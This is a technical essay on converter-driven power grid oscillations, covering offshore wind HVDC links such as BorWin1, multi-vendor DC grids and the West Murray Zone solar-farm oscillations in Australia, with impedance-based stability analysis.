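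The farm eventually recovered. offshoreWIND.biz's *Bard Offshore 1 Clocks Up 3 TWh of Generated Power* (2016) reports that the farm generated a terawatt-hour between November 2015 and June 2016, nearly half of what it could have produced at full output. The previous two terawatt-hours had taken more than two years. Beloqui Larumbe's account does not include the remedy, so we cannot tell from the recovery alone which change worked.

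Later research papers put the BorWin1 oscillation between 250 and 350 Hz. That range is somewhat uncertain, because Wachter, Gröll and Hagenmeyer's *Survey of real-world grid incidents* reports the same two figures for resonances that disrupted the commissioning of an unnamed German offshore link around 2019. The 451 Hz oscillation that Beloqui Larumbe describes on a TenneT link was a separate event.

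### How a converter feeds a resonance

The capacitance of the cables resonates with the inductance of the transformers, as the series capacitors in Texas did with the lines. *Criterion for the Electrical Resonance Stability of Offshore Wind Power Plants* (Cheah-Mane, Sainz and colleagues, 2017) puts these resonances at roughly 100 to 1,000 Hz in wind farms connected by direct-current links. *Control System Interaction in the VSC HVDC Grid Connected Offshore Wind Power* treats some resonance within the frequency range of the turbines' controllers as inevitable because there is so much submarine cable.

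Cheah-Mane and colleagues use the resistance form of the impedance test, in which the total at the resonant frequency has to be positive:

R_T = R_g + R_c > 0

R_c is the resistance of the link's offshore converter, and R_g is the resistance of everything else offshore, including the turbines. The test works in this form only when the resistances are small compared with the reactances, as they usually are in these networks.

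Their formula also gives how fast an oscillation grows or dies out. Each swing is about exp(−πR_T/X) times the size of the one before, where X is the converter's reactance at the resonant frequency. If R_T is 2 percent of X, each swing is 6 percent smaller than the last. At minus 2 percent, each swing is 6.5 percent larger, and a 300 Hz oscillation doubles in under 40 milliseconds. The plant controllers on the French network described earlier send a command every 60 milliseconds at best, so they could not have intervened in time.

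The negative resistance comes from how the offshore converter controls its voltage. In the model, the converter's impedance is that of its coils and transformer divided by (1 + F), where F is the response of the voltage controller. In a pure coil, the voltage runs a quarter of a cycle (90 degrees) ahead of the current, and the resistance is zero. Part of the controller adds up past errors, like the regulator in the earlier worked example, and responds late. Dividing by a late response pushes the angle beyond 90 degrees, where resistance is negative. The coils' own resistance counteracts this, but designers have kept it small.

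Delays in a converter's controls cause more trouble at higher frequencies. In *High‐frequency resonance in HVDC and wind systems*, Sun, Vieto and Buchhagen (2023) identify two delays as a common root cause, one in the control calculations and one in turning their result into switch movements. Half a cycle lasts 1.7 milliseconds at 300 Hz and 0.4 milliseconds at 1,270 Hz, so a delay too short to matter for any of the Texas oscillations can reverse the effect of a correction at these frequencies.

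Cheah-Mane and colleagues show that the offshore converter can become unstable without a second controller, when only the cables and transformers are connected and the turbines are not. They cite interactions between the offshore converter and the cable network at DolWin1, another link that ABB built for TenneT, and warnings from industry working groups about instability when operators first energise an offshore grid. Connecting the turbines can make the system more or less stable, since their controls may add positive or negative resistance.

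### Was it a clash between two makers?

The accounts of BorWin1 differ in emphasis. Buchhagen and colleagues describe converters resonating with the grid, while Beloqui Larumbe describes the wind farm interacting with the converter station. Wachter and colleagues describe a 2013 event in Germany that closely resembles BorWin1, though they do not name the link. They attribute the event to the large capacitance of the cables, which lowered the network's resonant frequency. Cheng and colleagues attribute oscillations of up to 800 Hz at European offshore wind farms to the farms and their collector cables, and do not mention the direct-current link.

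These descriptions are compatible, because the cables and filters roughly determined the resonance's frequency, while control software determined whether the oscillation grew. It is harder to tell how much the link's software and the turbines' software each contributed. The oscillation appeared as the farm reached full output, which suggests that the turbines contributed, because a fault in the link and cables alone could have appeared with the turbines switched off. But adding turbines also connects more transformers and filters, which shift the resonance regardless of the software.

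In *Understanding the Origin of Oscillatory Phenomena Observed Between Wind Farms and HVDC*, Amin and Molinas use a simulation to show how two controllers can jointly cause an oscillation. They modelled two 56-megawatt wind farms feeding a 200-megawatt-class link. The system performed poorly until they gave the offshore converter a feedback loop to control its alternating voltage. An oscillation then appeared at around 15 Hz, which they removed by adding a damping loop to the same converter. More generally, they found that the system was stable when the link's converter reacted faster than the turbines' inverters.

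No single company controls the ratio in that rule. A turbine maker could speed up its inverters for a good reason, pass every test on an ideal grid, and still destabilise a link whose software had not changed. The same could happen if one company made both products but its departments did not coordinate. The oscillations Amin and Molinas simulated had a much lower frequency than those reported for BorWin1, and they acknowledge that engineers do not fully understand what causes the oscillations seen in the field.

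BorWin1 is good evidence that converters can destabilise a cable network that planners had thought safe, fair evidence that two sets of controls were involved, and weak evidence that having two makers caused the trouble. The split between companies probably did matter in the investigation, which needed the cooperation of a grid operator, a link supplier and a wind farm operator, each of which stood to lose money if blamed.

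### What other links revealed

The 451 Hz event shows that a small change to the network can cause large oscillations. A wind farm was running normally on a TenneT link when operators energised an alternating-current cable to connect a second farm to the same offshore station. The cable shifted the resonance that the first farm's converters faced. Large oscillations began immediately and the link tripped. The second farm's turbines were not needed to cause this.

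Grids on land can produce the same effect. Wachter and colleagues describe a link in China where the disconnection of several transmission lines in 2017 set off a 1,270 Hz resonance between the converter and the alternating-current grid. Later analysis found that the converter had negative resistance at high frequencies, caused by control delay combined with a feedforward term, which passes the measured voltage straight into the converter's output command. Around the same year, switching in the German onshore grid set off a sustained distortion at 1,500 to 1,800 Hz in a link serving an offshore wind farm, and a software update fixed it.

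Software is an attractive remedy because it avoids bulky extra hardware. At the German link with resonances at 250 and 350 Hz, engineers ruled out adding filters made of coils and capacitors because they would have cost too much and taken up too much space. Instead, they used the converter's software to damp the oscillation. The developers describe this as the first practical use of the method on a large offshore wind link.

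The link between France and Spain is the most troubling case for anyone who relies on simulation. It tripped in 2015 after a 1,700 Hz oscillation with the surrounding grid. None of the manufacturers' software models reproduced the oscillation, even though the manufacturers knew the code best. The Texas simulations had at least produced oscillations, if sometimes with the wrong damping. Investigators managed to recreate the French-Spanish event only with physical replicas of the control equipment.

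### Several makers on one direct-current grid

One company built both of BorWin1's converter stations. This is the normal arrangement, and it keeps the direct-current side simple. One station holds the direct voltage steady while the other passes on whatever power the wind farm produces. If their controls conflict, the company has the code for both stations and is responsible for fixing the problem under a single contract.

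European grid operators want to join such links into networks so that several wind farms and countries can share the same cables. Buying every station of a growing network from the company that built the first one would be impractical. But on a shared direct-current grid, each station affects the voltage that all the others measure, and that voltage changes quickly. Suppose the grid's capacitors hold as much energy as the grid carries in 40 milliseconds. If half of the outgoing power suddenly can't leave the grid, the voltage rises by 10 percent in about 17 milliseconds. That leaves little time for a central computer to collect data from the stations and send each one instructions.

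Each station therefore has to react to the voltage by itself, usually under a droop rule that makes it export more power when the voltage rises and less when it falls. For example, one station might export an extra 200 megawatts for each percent the voltage is above normal, and another an extra 100. If a third station fails and leaves a surplus of 900 megawatts, the voltage settles 3 percent above normal, with the first station exporting an extra 600 megawatts and the second an extra 300. This result depends on both makers' settings, and neither maker chose it.

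How the stations behave before they settle also matters. If the second station reacts much faster, it takes most of the surplus at first and may reach its current limit. It then stops following the droop rule, and the grid no longer behaves as the first station's designers assumed. With a few more stations, and the cable resonances between them, testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Three makers can supply four stations in 81 ways, and each would need testing with different power flows and with cables out of service.

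### The case for secrecy and the case for disclosure

Manufacturers have serious reasons to keep their control code private. Much of the hardware is similar across suppliers, so a good deal of a company's advantage lies in its software, and the other companies on a shared grid are its direct competitors. Disclosure also complicates liability, because a manufacturer may no longer be willing to guarantee its equipment if a grid operator or a rival changes a setting after reading the code.

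Operators have to keep the whole system stable and use each converter for decades. A black-box model may let them predict an oscillation, but it doesn't let them identify which part of the control causes it or what else a change would affect. Wachter and colleagues consider open-source control software, or at least open models, highly important when operators combine systems from different vendors.

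Impedance curves partly solve this problem, because an operator can add up the curves of several makers' converters without seeing their code. Cheah-Mane and colleagues recommend using impedance where detailed design information is unavailable. But each curve describes only small disturbances around one operating condition, so it can miss what happens when a converter reaches a limit. A curve is also only as accurate as its source. One calculated from the models of the France–Spain link would presumably have missed the 1,700 Hz oscillation, as the models themselves did.

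### Europe's rules and joint tests

The EU's network code for direct-current connections became law in 2016. Under its Article 29, when a new converter station will be electrically close to other converters or plants, the grid operator may require a study to show that they will not disturb one another. The station's owner carries out the study, and the other parties must contribute data and models. Article 31 covers the twisting of generator shafts. *Interactions between HVDC*, which gives guidance on both articles and comes from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, covers resonances with the network, control interactions between converters, and shaft oscillations.

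German grid operators have since set their own requirement that any offshore wind farm connecting through a direct-current link provide a harmonic stability study (Kerfin and Nguyen, 2025, *Offshore Grid Connection Requirements*). They define harmonic stability to cover unintended control interactions both below and above the grid's own frequency, which would include the kind of oscillation that stopped BARD Offshore 1. But the farm's engineers still need an accurate description of a converter station that another company designed.

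Two European projects have tried to get around the secrecy problem by having competitors test their equipment together. In Best Paths (2014–2018), the French grid operator RTE led a demonstration with controls from ABB, General Electric and Siemens. The engineers first combined the companies' software models in simulated direct-current grids, then connected real control hardware to a real-time simulator. The companies did not have to show one another their code. The France–Spain event is a strong reason to include the second stage, since only hardware reproduced it.

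InterOPERA, which began in January 2023 under the French research centre SuperGrid Institute, starts earlier in the process. It brings together grid operators, wind developers, turbine manufacturers and the three large European converter suppliers, now called Hitachi Energy, GE Vernova and Siemens Energy. They first agree on functional requirements for how a station must behave at its terminals, such as how its power must respond to the direct voltage. Each maker decides how to meet these requirements. The participants then define standard interfaces for the signals that stations exchange with each other and with a controller for the whole grid. They use joint simulations and tests with control hardware to check whether products designed separately to these requirements work together. The project is due to run into 2027.

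Such requirements reduce the number of combinations that need testing if they cover the behaviour that matters. Behaviour at several hundred hertz is harder to specify than a droop setting because it depends on delays and internal loops that a maker may change in a routine software update. Wachter and colleagues report that ruling out negative resistance after the 2017 event in China would take extensive simulation of the possible combinations of equipment and operating states.

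The other difficulty is deciding who pays for remedies, and InterOPERA's remit covers contracts as well as engineering. Under Article 29, the owner of the new station must carry out any remedies the study identifies. This rule is workable when one station joins an established grid, although it can make the newcomer pay for a weakness in older equipment. It doesn't establish who is responsible when several makers deliver their stations at the same time.

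Physics also doesn't determine which side is to blame. If the link's converter contributes −3 ohms of resistance at a resonance and the rest of the network contributes +2, the total is −1, and an extra 2 ohms from either side would make the system stable. A contract could assign the blame by requiring every device to have positive resistance at all frequencies, and the converter's maker would then pay. But Cheah-Mane and colleagues point out that a system can be stable even if some parts fail that condition, as long as the others compensate. The stricter rule would make disputes easier to settle, but it would also reject some equipment that would have worked.

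## Five Australian solar farms with the same inverters, 2018 to 2020

Five solar farms in the West Murray Zone of south-eastern Australia could together keep the grid's voltage oscillating at about 7 to 8 Hz after a fault on a single line. All five used inverters from one German company, SMA, so engineers did not have to reconcile software from rival manufacturers. The farms were Bannerton, Gannawarra, Karadoc and Wemen in Victoria and Broken Hill in New South Wales, with a combined capacity of more than 350 MW.

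The zone has plenty of sun and wind but is far from the large spinning generators that hold the voltage steady. AEMO's *Power System Limitations in North Western Victoria* (2019) describes it as remote and electrically weak. Developers could build a solar farm there in months, while a new transmission line took years.

### How AEMO found the oscillation

Accounts differ on when the problem began. Cheng and colleagues report that a similar 7 Hz oscillation appeared in 2015, with the voltage swinging by 5 percent peak to peak, but they do not name the plants involved. *Identifying Potential Sub-Synchronous Oscillations Using Impedance Scan Approach* (Shah, Lu and Modi, 2024) dates the incident to 2018 and attributes it to the five farms, which it says began oscillating at 8 Hz after a nearby 220-kilovolt circuit was disconnected. Scott Partlin, who coordinated SMA's response, told pv magazine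 Australia that AEMO contacted the company about low-level oscillations in late 2018 and confirmed a problem by about April 2019.

In 2019 AEMO built a wide-area electromagnetic transient (EMT) model of the Victorian and New South Wales networks, using the inverter manufacturers' own models. Engineers could now simulate a line fault with the fast controls of many plants running at once. In the simulations, a single line fault left the five farms in a sustained oscillation, even with every other line in service. The swings were larger and lasted longer than permitted. Lightning or a bushfire can cause such a fault at any time, so operators have to keep the grid stable through it. AEMO concluded that each farm's response made the others' responses worse.

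Engineers missed this in earlier studies of the farms because they used simpler models. According to AEMO's August slides (2020), the owners had committed to the projects before Australia's system strength rules changed and before detailed simulation became normal for new connections. Partlin also blamed the approval process. SMA had an interest in that explanation, but AEMO's account of the timing supports it.

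In written answers after a November workshop, AEMO (2020) estimated that the simpler software still captures at least 90 percent of relevant stability problems with a fraction of the time and computing resources. But AEMO also acknowledged that its preliminary screening, which relies on fault levels, does not predict control interactions, by then the most common system strength problem on Australia's main grid.

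On 30 November and 1 December 2019, AEMO and the network companies tested the prediction on the real grid. Badrzadeh's *Power system operation with high share of inverter-based resources* reports that in one test, when a line opened and automatically closed again, the simulated voltage closely matched the recorded one. This match is better evidence than the Texas simulations of 2017, because AEMO made its prediction before the test.

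With the model's help, AEMO had chosen a limit that allowed half of the farms' inverters to stay online. The tests also indicated that this limit might have been too high and that AEMO might have to disconnect more inverters.

A match in voltage also does not prove which plants are responsible. Shah and colleagues warn that engineers can blame the wrong source if they adjust a model's settings until it reproduces an oscillation. The stronger evidence is that changes at the five farms reduced the oscillation, first in simulation when AEMO switched inverters off and later on the real grid when SMA changed the software. This shows that the changes were enough to fix the problem, but other equipment in the zone may also have contributed to it.

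### Why switching off inverters helped

Operators often respond to an oscillation by telling a plant to produce less. Cheng and colleagues report that this helped at a 60-megawatt wind farm in Oklahoma in 2012, which had begun to oscillate at 3 Hz after a line outage. In West Murray, however, Badrzadeh found that reducing the farms' output, even to zero, had a negligible effect as long as all the inverters stayed online. Taking some inverters offline made the swings smaller.

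AEMO does not explain this result in detail, but the likely reason is that an inverter exporting no power can still be part of the feedback loop. It still tracks the grid's voltage and can still adjust its reactive current, which changes the voltage that the other inverters measure. Disconnecting it removes that response.

In the earlier worked example, too, the combined gain depends on the number of controllers but not on how much active power the plants export. That example describes slow plant controllers, whereas the West Murray problem seems to have involved faster controls inside the inverters, so only the principle applies here. Similarly, a farm with a short-circuit ratio of 2 has a ratio of 4 when half of its inverters are off, because the same fault power now supports half as much equipment.

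### The cost of waiting

AEMO imposed the limits on 13 September 2019 and provisionally lifted them on 24 April 2020. pv magazine's *Australia's AEMO radically curtails output of five large solar farms* (2019) reports that Gannawarra, for example, had to cut its output from 50 MW to 25 MW. Together, the farms lost about 170 MW of available capacity, according to RenewEconomy's *Grid “balanced on a knife edge”*.

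The owners claimed that this cost them 1 million Australian dollars a day, which looks high. Even if the missing 170 MW had run at full power day and night, the loss would be A$245 per megawatt-hour. A solar farm produces perhaps a third of that energy, so the loss would be more than A$700 per megawatt-hour, several times the usual wholesale price at the time. The owners may have included contract penalties or other costs, or described their worst days.

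The effect on other projects was probably larger. pv magazine's *Collaborative digital fixes for the energy transition* (2020) reports that the connection process stopped for about 45 other solar and wind projects in the region, some of them still only proposals. AEMO argued that it could not assess a new plant until it knew how the existing five would behave, because their settings would affect the result. The 106-megawatt Yatpool solar farm, next to Karadoc, was among the delayed projects.

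These projects were also held back by limited line capacity. Developers had committed to about 1,200 MW of new plants and applied to connect another 3,000 MW, but AEMO estimated that the zone's lines could carry at most 1,700 MW without overheating. Many of the projects would have faced delays or restrictions even if every inverter had been stable.

Connections resumed slowly after the fix. The 220-megawatt Limondale solar farm completed registration in July 2020, and Darlington Point received permission to begin commissioning in August, according to pv magazine's *Edify Energy connects Australia's largest PV farm to troubled section of grid* (2020). AEMO assessed the waiting projects in sequence. It explained that developers change their plant models many times before completion, and that each plant in the zone would need settings, and sometimes equipment, suited to its location. About a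 year after the fix, AEMO was finishing the last of the committed projects and starting on the others.

### How SMA changed the controls

AEMO considered two longer-term remedies. One was to install synchronous condensers, large spinning machines that generate no power but strengthen the grid around them. In December 2019 AEMO declared that the zone needed another 312 megavolt-amperes of fault level at Red Cliffs, in north-west Victoria, which it hoped to obtain by January 2021. The other was to change the inverters' software, which would be quicker and need no new hardware. Badrzadeh reports that changes to some control loops and settings could practically eliminate the oscillation.

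According to AEMO's workshop answers, engineers on several Australian projects found that slowing the controls did not by itself stop low-frequency oscillations, and they had to make many other changes.

SMA also could not test its ideas alone because, as in Texas, confidentiality rules kept manufacturers from seeing the full model of the system their products would operate in. SMA's engineers travelled from Germany to work with AEMO, which then tried the new controls in its wide-area model. A shortage of high-speed recorders in that part of the network slowed the work further.

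Cheng and colleagues describe two changes inside the inverters: new phase-locked loop (PLL) settings and an added loop that quickly adjusts reactive current. pv magazine Australia reports that the update differed between farms. At the one farm with an older inverter model, the Sunny Central 800CP-XT, SMA changed the settings used to synchronise with the grid. For the other four, which had the newer Sunny Central EV series, SMA developed a new control method that presumably includes the reactive-current loop.

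Partlin said the new settings let the older inverters "lock back onto" the grid more quickly after certain faults. Making the PLL slower, as is usually advised on a weak grid, could have this effect, because a PLL that corrects its estimate too sharply can overshoot several times before it settles. Partlin did not say whether SMA had raised or lowered the gain.

The reactive-current loop has to be fast because half a cycle at 7 Hz lasts only 71 milliseconds, less than the delay in many plant controllers. A loop inside the inverter can supply reactive current while the voltage is still low and withdraw it while the voltage is still high. This fits Fan's conclusion that fast voltage control belongs in the inverter.

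AEMO and the network companies approved the changes in late March 2020. The five farms tested them together in April, running overlapping tests that gradually raised their combined output. AEMO's *Constraints lifted for West Murray solar farms* (2020) quotes the head of Edify, a company behind Gannawarra, who counted 12 tests at individual generators and four across the wider network within five days. AEMO lifted the limits that week but continued to monitor the farms. In August, a separate oscillation appeared in the zone, at 17 to 19 Hz rather than the earlier 7 to 8 Hz.

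### Did it matter that one company made all the inverters?

AEMO, SMA and the trade press all confirm that the five farms used SMA inverters, so a conflict between different manufacturers' inverters cannot explain how the farms reinforced one another. Identical settings may have made the farms respond alike, but this is an inference, and the evidence for it is mixed.

The idea is plausible because controllers with the same software and delays tend to act at the same moment, so their effects add up fully. Suppose five controllers each make a correction of size 1 at the frequency of the oscillation. If they act in step, the total is 5. If their timing is spread evenly over a third of a cycle, the total is about 3.7, and over half a cycle it is about 2.4. A group of identical controllers can therefore produce a larger combined response than a varied group of the same size.

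All five farms that AEMO singled out had the same inverter supplier, which is also suggestive. pv magazine reports that the zone had 1.7 gigawatts of installed generation by February 2020, of which the five made up about a fifth. If half of the plants in the zone had used SMA inverters, five chosen at random would all have had them only about 3 percent of the time. But SMA's real share may have been higher, AEMO did not identify the farms at random, and their positions on the network also mattered.

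However, the farms did not have identical equipment. They used at least two generations of inverter, which needed different updates, and none of the published accounts establishes that their settings were the same. Even identical inverters can respond differently if the grid around them differs. Cheng and colleagues report that in AEMO's simulations, some inverter-based plants supplied reactive power in phase with the voltage swing, which pushes the voltage higher when it is already high. Others supplied it out of phase, which pulls the voltage back. Some plants also had a much larger effect than others. These results cover the wider zone, which also has wind farms and other converters, so they do not show how much the five farms differed from one another, but they make it harder to assume that every controller moved together.

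Badrzadeh's comparison of the new and original settings better supports a narrower explanation, that the original settings assumed a stronger grid than the farms actually had. The farms could have shared this assumption even if some of their settings differed. Several companies could have made the same mistake in their controllers, particularly if each had tested its product on the assumption that few other inverters were nearby.

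The evidence partly supports the claim that a joint fix was possible because all the inverters came from one manufacturer. pv magazine Australia links the shared brand to SMA's ability to offer a collective solution, and AEMO credits SMA's cooperation. SMA could develop the changes for all five farms without showing its code to a competitor. AEMO also noted that no generator could have implemented a simple solution alone, so they had to coordinate.

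But nobody tested whether several manufacturers could have done the same. After the Texas oscillations of 2017, two turbine makers worked on separate changes to their controls. Having one supplier probably made the Australian repair easier, but may not have been necessary. It also meant a mistake in the new software could have affected several farms at once. Partlin acknowledged that the new control method carried significant risk, so the farms had good reason to raise their output in stages.

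## Three Australian solar farms and the 17 Hz oscillation, 2020 to 2023

In August 2020, four months after SMA's software changes stopped the 7 to 8 Hz oscillation, a faster one appeared in the West Murray Zone. The voltage swung 15 to 20 times a second, usually by less than 1 percent, for between a few seconds and 45 minutes. The oscillation often started without any disturbance on the network. AEMO took more than two and a half years to link it to low sunlight at solar farms. One farm was essential to the oscillation, but it is less clear whether that farm could have sustained it without its neighbours.

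### Ruling out suspects

AEMO's *West Murray Zone Power System Oscillations 2020-2021* (2023) describes the first observed oscillation. On 20 August 2020, a 220-kilovolt line tripped because of a wrong relay setting. An automatic scheme then disconnected 184 MW of wind power, and the Wemen solar farm tripped unexpectedly, removing another 63 MW. Within seconds, the voltage at the Red Cliffs substation began to oscillate at about 19 Hz, with a peak-to-peak swing of 0.65 percent. The oscillation lasted about 30 seconds.

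The oscillation returned the next day, and again on 2 September, without any disturbance, so the line trip no longer looked like the cause. AEMO built a tool to monitor the voltage at Red Cliffs. From October 2020, the tool recorded every oscillation above 0.5 percent, according to AEMO's *Sub-synchronous oscillations in the West Murray area* (2021). AEMO also released sample recordings so that other companies could try to explain the oscillations, according to its *Power System Oscillations*.

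The investigators then worked by elimination. Engineers switched a voltage-control device at Horsham to manual, and the oscillation continued. It also appeared eight times while the Murraylink direct-current link was out of service. In May 2021, an outage separated north-west Victoria from New South Wales on the 220-kilovolt network. The swing at Red Cliffs reached 2.2 percent, the highest AEMO ever recorded there, while two substations on the New South Wales side showed no significant oscillation. This made plants in New South Wales an unlikely source. Changes in local electricity demand coincided with only some of the events.

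Five solar farms in north-west Victoria remained: Bannerton, Karadoc, Kiamal, Wemen and Yatpool. AEMO checked whether each farm's reactive power rose and fell in step with the voltage, which would suggest that the farm was adding to the oscillation. Bannerton and Wemen did this only at some moments, even within a single event. Yatpool did it in every event with usable data, but it had not been commissioned by August 2020. On three occasions the oscillation continued even though Wemen had tripped or was producing little or no power.

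Ruling out plants one at a time works poorly when several contribute. If an oscillation continues without Wemen, then Wemen was not necessary for the oscillation that day, but it may still have made other events worse. In February 2023, after five detailed case studies, AEMO still described the cause as unclear.

### 16 November 2021

The largest recorded swings occurred on the morning of 16 November 2021, when one of two transformers at the Wemen terminal station was out for maintenance. The outage weakened the grid for the Wemen and Bannerton solar farms. AEMO's *West Murray Zone Power System Oscillations on 16 November 2021* (2023) reports that an oscillation of about 19 Hz began at 6:05 and lasted roughly 37 minutes.

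The voltage at Bannerton's connection point varied by up to 17 percent peak to peak, or about 8.5 percent either side of normal. At Wemen it varied by 9 percent, and at Red Cliffs by only 1.94 percent. The swing was probably smaller at Red Cliffs because the 220-kilovolt network there is stronger than the 66-kilovolt network that serves the two farms. Transmission voltages therefore stayed within their limits, even though the swings at Bannerton were almost nine times as large.

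About eight minutes into the event, 35 of the 39 inverters at Wemen tripped because voltage peaks at their terminals had exceeded their protection settings. This cut output by about 35 MW. The oscillation continued after they tripped, and they began reconnecting before it stopped. No customers lost power. From the following evening, AEMO limited Wemen and Bannerton to 15 inverters each, and it saw no significant oscillations before the transformer returned on 25 November.

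AEMO could not determine which plant had started the oscillation, partly because the farms' recorders did not all use the same GPS clock. A cycle at 19 Hz lasts 53 milliseconds, so a clock error of 26 milliseconds can make two plants that are oscillating in step appear to be oscillating in opposition. The farms also had not recorded several signals inside their inverters, including the voltage on the direct-current side, which later proved important.

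In June 2022, two meters at the Wemen substation provided better measurements. On that occasion, the Bannerton and Wemen solar farms swung together against the grid, and both fed energy into the oscillation. The measurements did not establish that either farm could have started it.

### The link to low sunlight

In March 2023, about a month after saying the cause was unclear, AEMO reported a breakthrough. AEMO's *Sub-synchronous oscillations in the West Murray Area* (2023) describes some correlation between changes in sunlight and the start of the oscillation in four events. AEMO had also reproduced the oscillation in a model, and an equipment manufacturer had developed a possible fix.

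*Analysis of IBR-driven Oscillations in the Australian Grid* (Modi and Shah, 2025) describes how engineers first modelled one plant at a time, connected to a simple simulated grid. They gradually reduced the sunlight but left the plant's power target unchanged. Of the four plants whose results the paper shows, one began an 18 Hz oscillation that did not die away, two oscillated at 22 and 25 Hz for less than a second, and the fourth did not oscillate. Increasing the sunlight caused no oscillation at any of them. In a model of the wider grid with all the solar farms connected, reducing the sunlight at one farm triggered an oscillation much like the recorded one, but the same reduction at another farm did not.

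The newest account is *Analysis, modelling and mitigation of sub-synchronous oscillations in a weak grid* (Farahani, Modi and colleagues, 2026). It identifies the root cause as unstable direct-current voltage at one plant after a drop in sunlight, combined with very low grid strength where the plant connects. The panels in a solar farm charge capacitors, and the inverter draws power from those capacitors to export to the grid. If a cloud passes while the farm's power target stays high, the inverter can draw more power than the panels supply. The capacitor voltage then falls, and the controller has to cut the export.

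On a weak grid, that cut also changes the alternating voltage, which affects how much power the inverter exports at a given current. This could create a feedback loop from the capacitors through the grid and back. This is a plausible reading of the finding, but AEMO has not published the control code that would confirm it.

The recorded oscillations fit low sunlight better than falling sunlight. During the event on 16 November 2021, sensors at Yatpool recorded steadily increasing sunlight, although they took only one reading a minute. The 45-minute event on 11 August 2021 began at about seven in the evening, when Wemen was producing about 2 MW and Bannerton about 0.5 MW. AEMO used four other events to show the correlation.

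The small swings may also have helped damage the shaft of a synchronous condenser, according to a hypothesis AEMO learned of in May 2023. AEMO's *Torsional mode excitation in synchronous condensers in West Murray Zone* (2023) explains that the shaft's natural twisting frequencies might respond to the oscillation. AEMO had not confirmed the hypothesis and noted other possible causes, such as the stress of starting up.

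### Step one: each farm alone

AEMO then worked with the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) in the United States to find out how much each farm contributed. They chose the three farms with the largest voltage swings nearby, which AEMO identifies only as solar farms 1, 2 and 3. The study applied the impedance test described earlier to EMT models that the farms' owners supplied.

First, the engineers connected each farm's model to an ideal voltage source and measured the farm's impedance, Zi. They could then calculate in a few seconds whether the farm would be stable on a simple grid of any chosen strength.

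In low sunlight, each of the three farms had its own poorly damped mode at 17 Hz. Low sunlight was set at 180 and high sunlight at 800, presumably in watts per square metre. As in the earlier simulations, the farms could reach their power target only in strong sunlight. Farm 1 was unstable at a short-circuit ratio of 2.1 and stable at 4.1. AEMO puts the limit for all three farms at about 2.5. The instability appeared at 17 Hz for farms 1 and 3 but at about 23.5 Hz for farm 2.

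The real grid was much stronger than that limit at all three farms. If each farm had been the only inverter-based plant in the area, this step would have predicted no sustained oscillation.

### The reversed test

The second step replaces the simple grid with a model of the real one, including all the other inverter-based plants. The usual impedance test assumes that this grid is stable without the farm under study. Shah, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *A Reversed Impedance-Based Stability Criterion for IBR Grids*, avoided this assumption by running the calculation backwards. Both versions rest on the same equation:

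N = Z − P

N is the number of times the curve of Zg/Zi circles the point −1 clockwise, where Zg is the impedance of the rest of the grid. Z is the number of growing oscillations with the farm connected, and P is the number without it. The usual test assumes that P is zero and uses the curve to find Z. The reversed test starts from a complete system known to be stable, so Z is zero and N equals −P. If the curve circles −1 counterclockwise, the grid would become unstable without the farm, and if it does not circle −1, the grid would remain stable.

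"Without the farm" here means that the farm still delivers its power, but the calculation removes its reactions to changes in voltage. Physically disconnecting a farm would also change the power flows, which could alter the behaviour of every other plant.

The main advantage of the reversed test is that engineers can study one farm at a time. It needs only a two-by-two table for the farm and another for the rest of the grid. The usual method for a whole region needs a single table with two rows and two columns for every plant. With 20 plants, that table has 1,600 entries at each frequency, and engineers must measure from every connection point to fill it in.

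AEMO argues that engineers can assume a stable system when investigating an oscillation, because the system was stable just before the oscillation began and a farm's contribution probably did not change much in between. The second point would be a poor assumption for farm 3, whose 17 Hz mode appeared only in low sunlight, but the study did not depend on it. The engineers scanned the grid while farm 3 was in a stable condition and used the reversed test to check that the grid would stay stable without the farm. They then returned to the usual test, using the low-sunlight impedance of farm 3 from step one.

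### Step two: the farms together

When farms 1 and 2 had strong sunlight and farm 3 did not, farm 3 formed a damped 17 Hz mode with the grid. When farms 1 and 2 also had low sunlight, the grid around farm 3 had its own damped mode at 23 Hz. Adding farm 3 in low sunlight moved that mode to 17 Hz and made its damping slightly negative.

The frequency changed because the mode no longer belonged to the grid alone. With the farm connected, the impedance at the connection point is

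Zg × Zi / (Zg + Zi)

which becomes very large where Zg and Zi nearly cancel. Without farm 3, the peak was at 23 Hz. With it, the two impedances nearly cancelled at 17 Hz. A full simulation confirmed the result. The grid was steady until the engineers reduced the sunlight at farm 3, and then it began to oscillate at 17 Hz.

The table below simplifies AEMO's results. The damping comes from AEMO's written description and the risk from its summary table.

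| Farm 1 | Farm 2 | Farm 3 | Damping of the 17 Hz mode | Risk of 17 Hz oscillation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High sun | High sun | Low sun | Positive | Low |
| Offline | Offline | Low sun | Barely positive | Medium |
| Low sun | Offline | Low sun | Negative | High |
| Offline | Low sun | Low sun | Negative | Medium |
| Low sun | Low sun | Low sun | Most negative | High |
| Low sun | Low sun | Offline | No system-wide 17 Hz mode | None |
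| Offline | Low sun | Offline | No system-wide 17 Hz mode | None |

AEMO's text and table disagree about the fourth row, in which farm 1 is offline. The text gives negative damping, but the table gives the same medium risk as when both neighbours are offline, a case in which the oscillation dies away. The table fits the rest of the study better, because AEMO found that farm 1 was the main source of the 23 Hz mode. AEMO also mislabels a related case elsewhere, so the text may contain a numbering mistake.

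Earlier publications from the same project do not settle the question, because neither Shah and colleagues in 2024 nor Modi and Shah list that combination. The risk ratings are also fairly imprecise. The 2024 paper, which numbers the farms differently, rates the risk at the key farm as low when both neighbours are offline, but AEMO later rated the same case as medium.

### Was farm 3 to blame?

Farm 3 was necessary for the oscillation. In the study, every case with a system-wide 17 Hz mode had farm 3 connected in low sunlight. AEMO's view was that removing farm 1 or farm 2 would not eliminate the risk.

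But farm 3 alone could not sustain the oscillation in this model. With both neighbours offline, the swing eventually died away, so at least one neighbour had to be online in low sunlight. According to the text, either neighbour was enough, but the table implies that farm 1 was necessary too. If the table is right, the reasons for blaming farm 3 also apply to farm 1.

Other evidence points more strongly to a single plant. Modi and Shah describe earlier simulations in which one plant oscillated without damping when connected alone to a grid of typical strength for its location. That plant was probably farm 3, although they do not use the same labels. Farahani and colleagues also attribute the oscillation to one plant and very low grid strength, but AEMO found in its 2025 study that the grid was too strong for any of the three farms to oscillate alone.

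The teams may disagree partly because they modelled different grid conditions, since an outage like the one in November 2021 lowers the ratio. Farm 3's damping on its own was also close to zero, so a small difference between models could change its sign. One plant was central in all the accounts, but they don't establish how often neighbouring plants were also needed to produce the oscillation.

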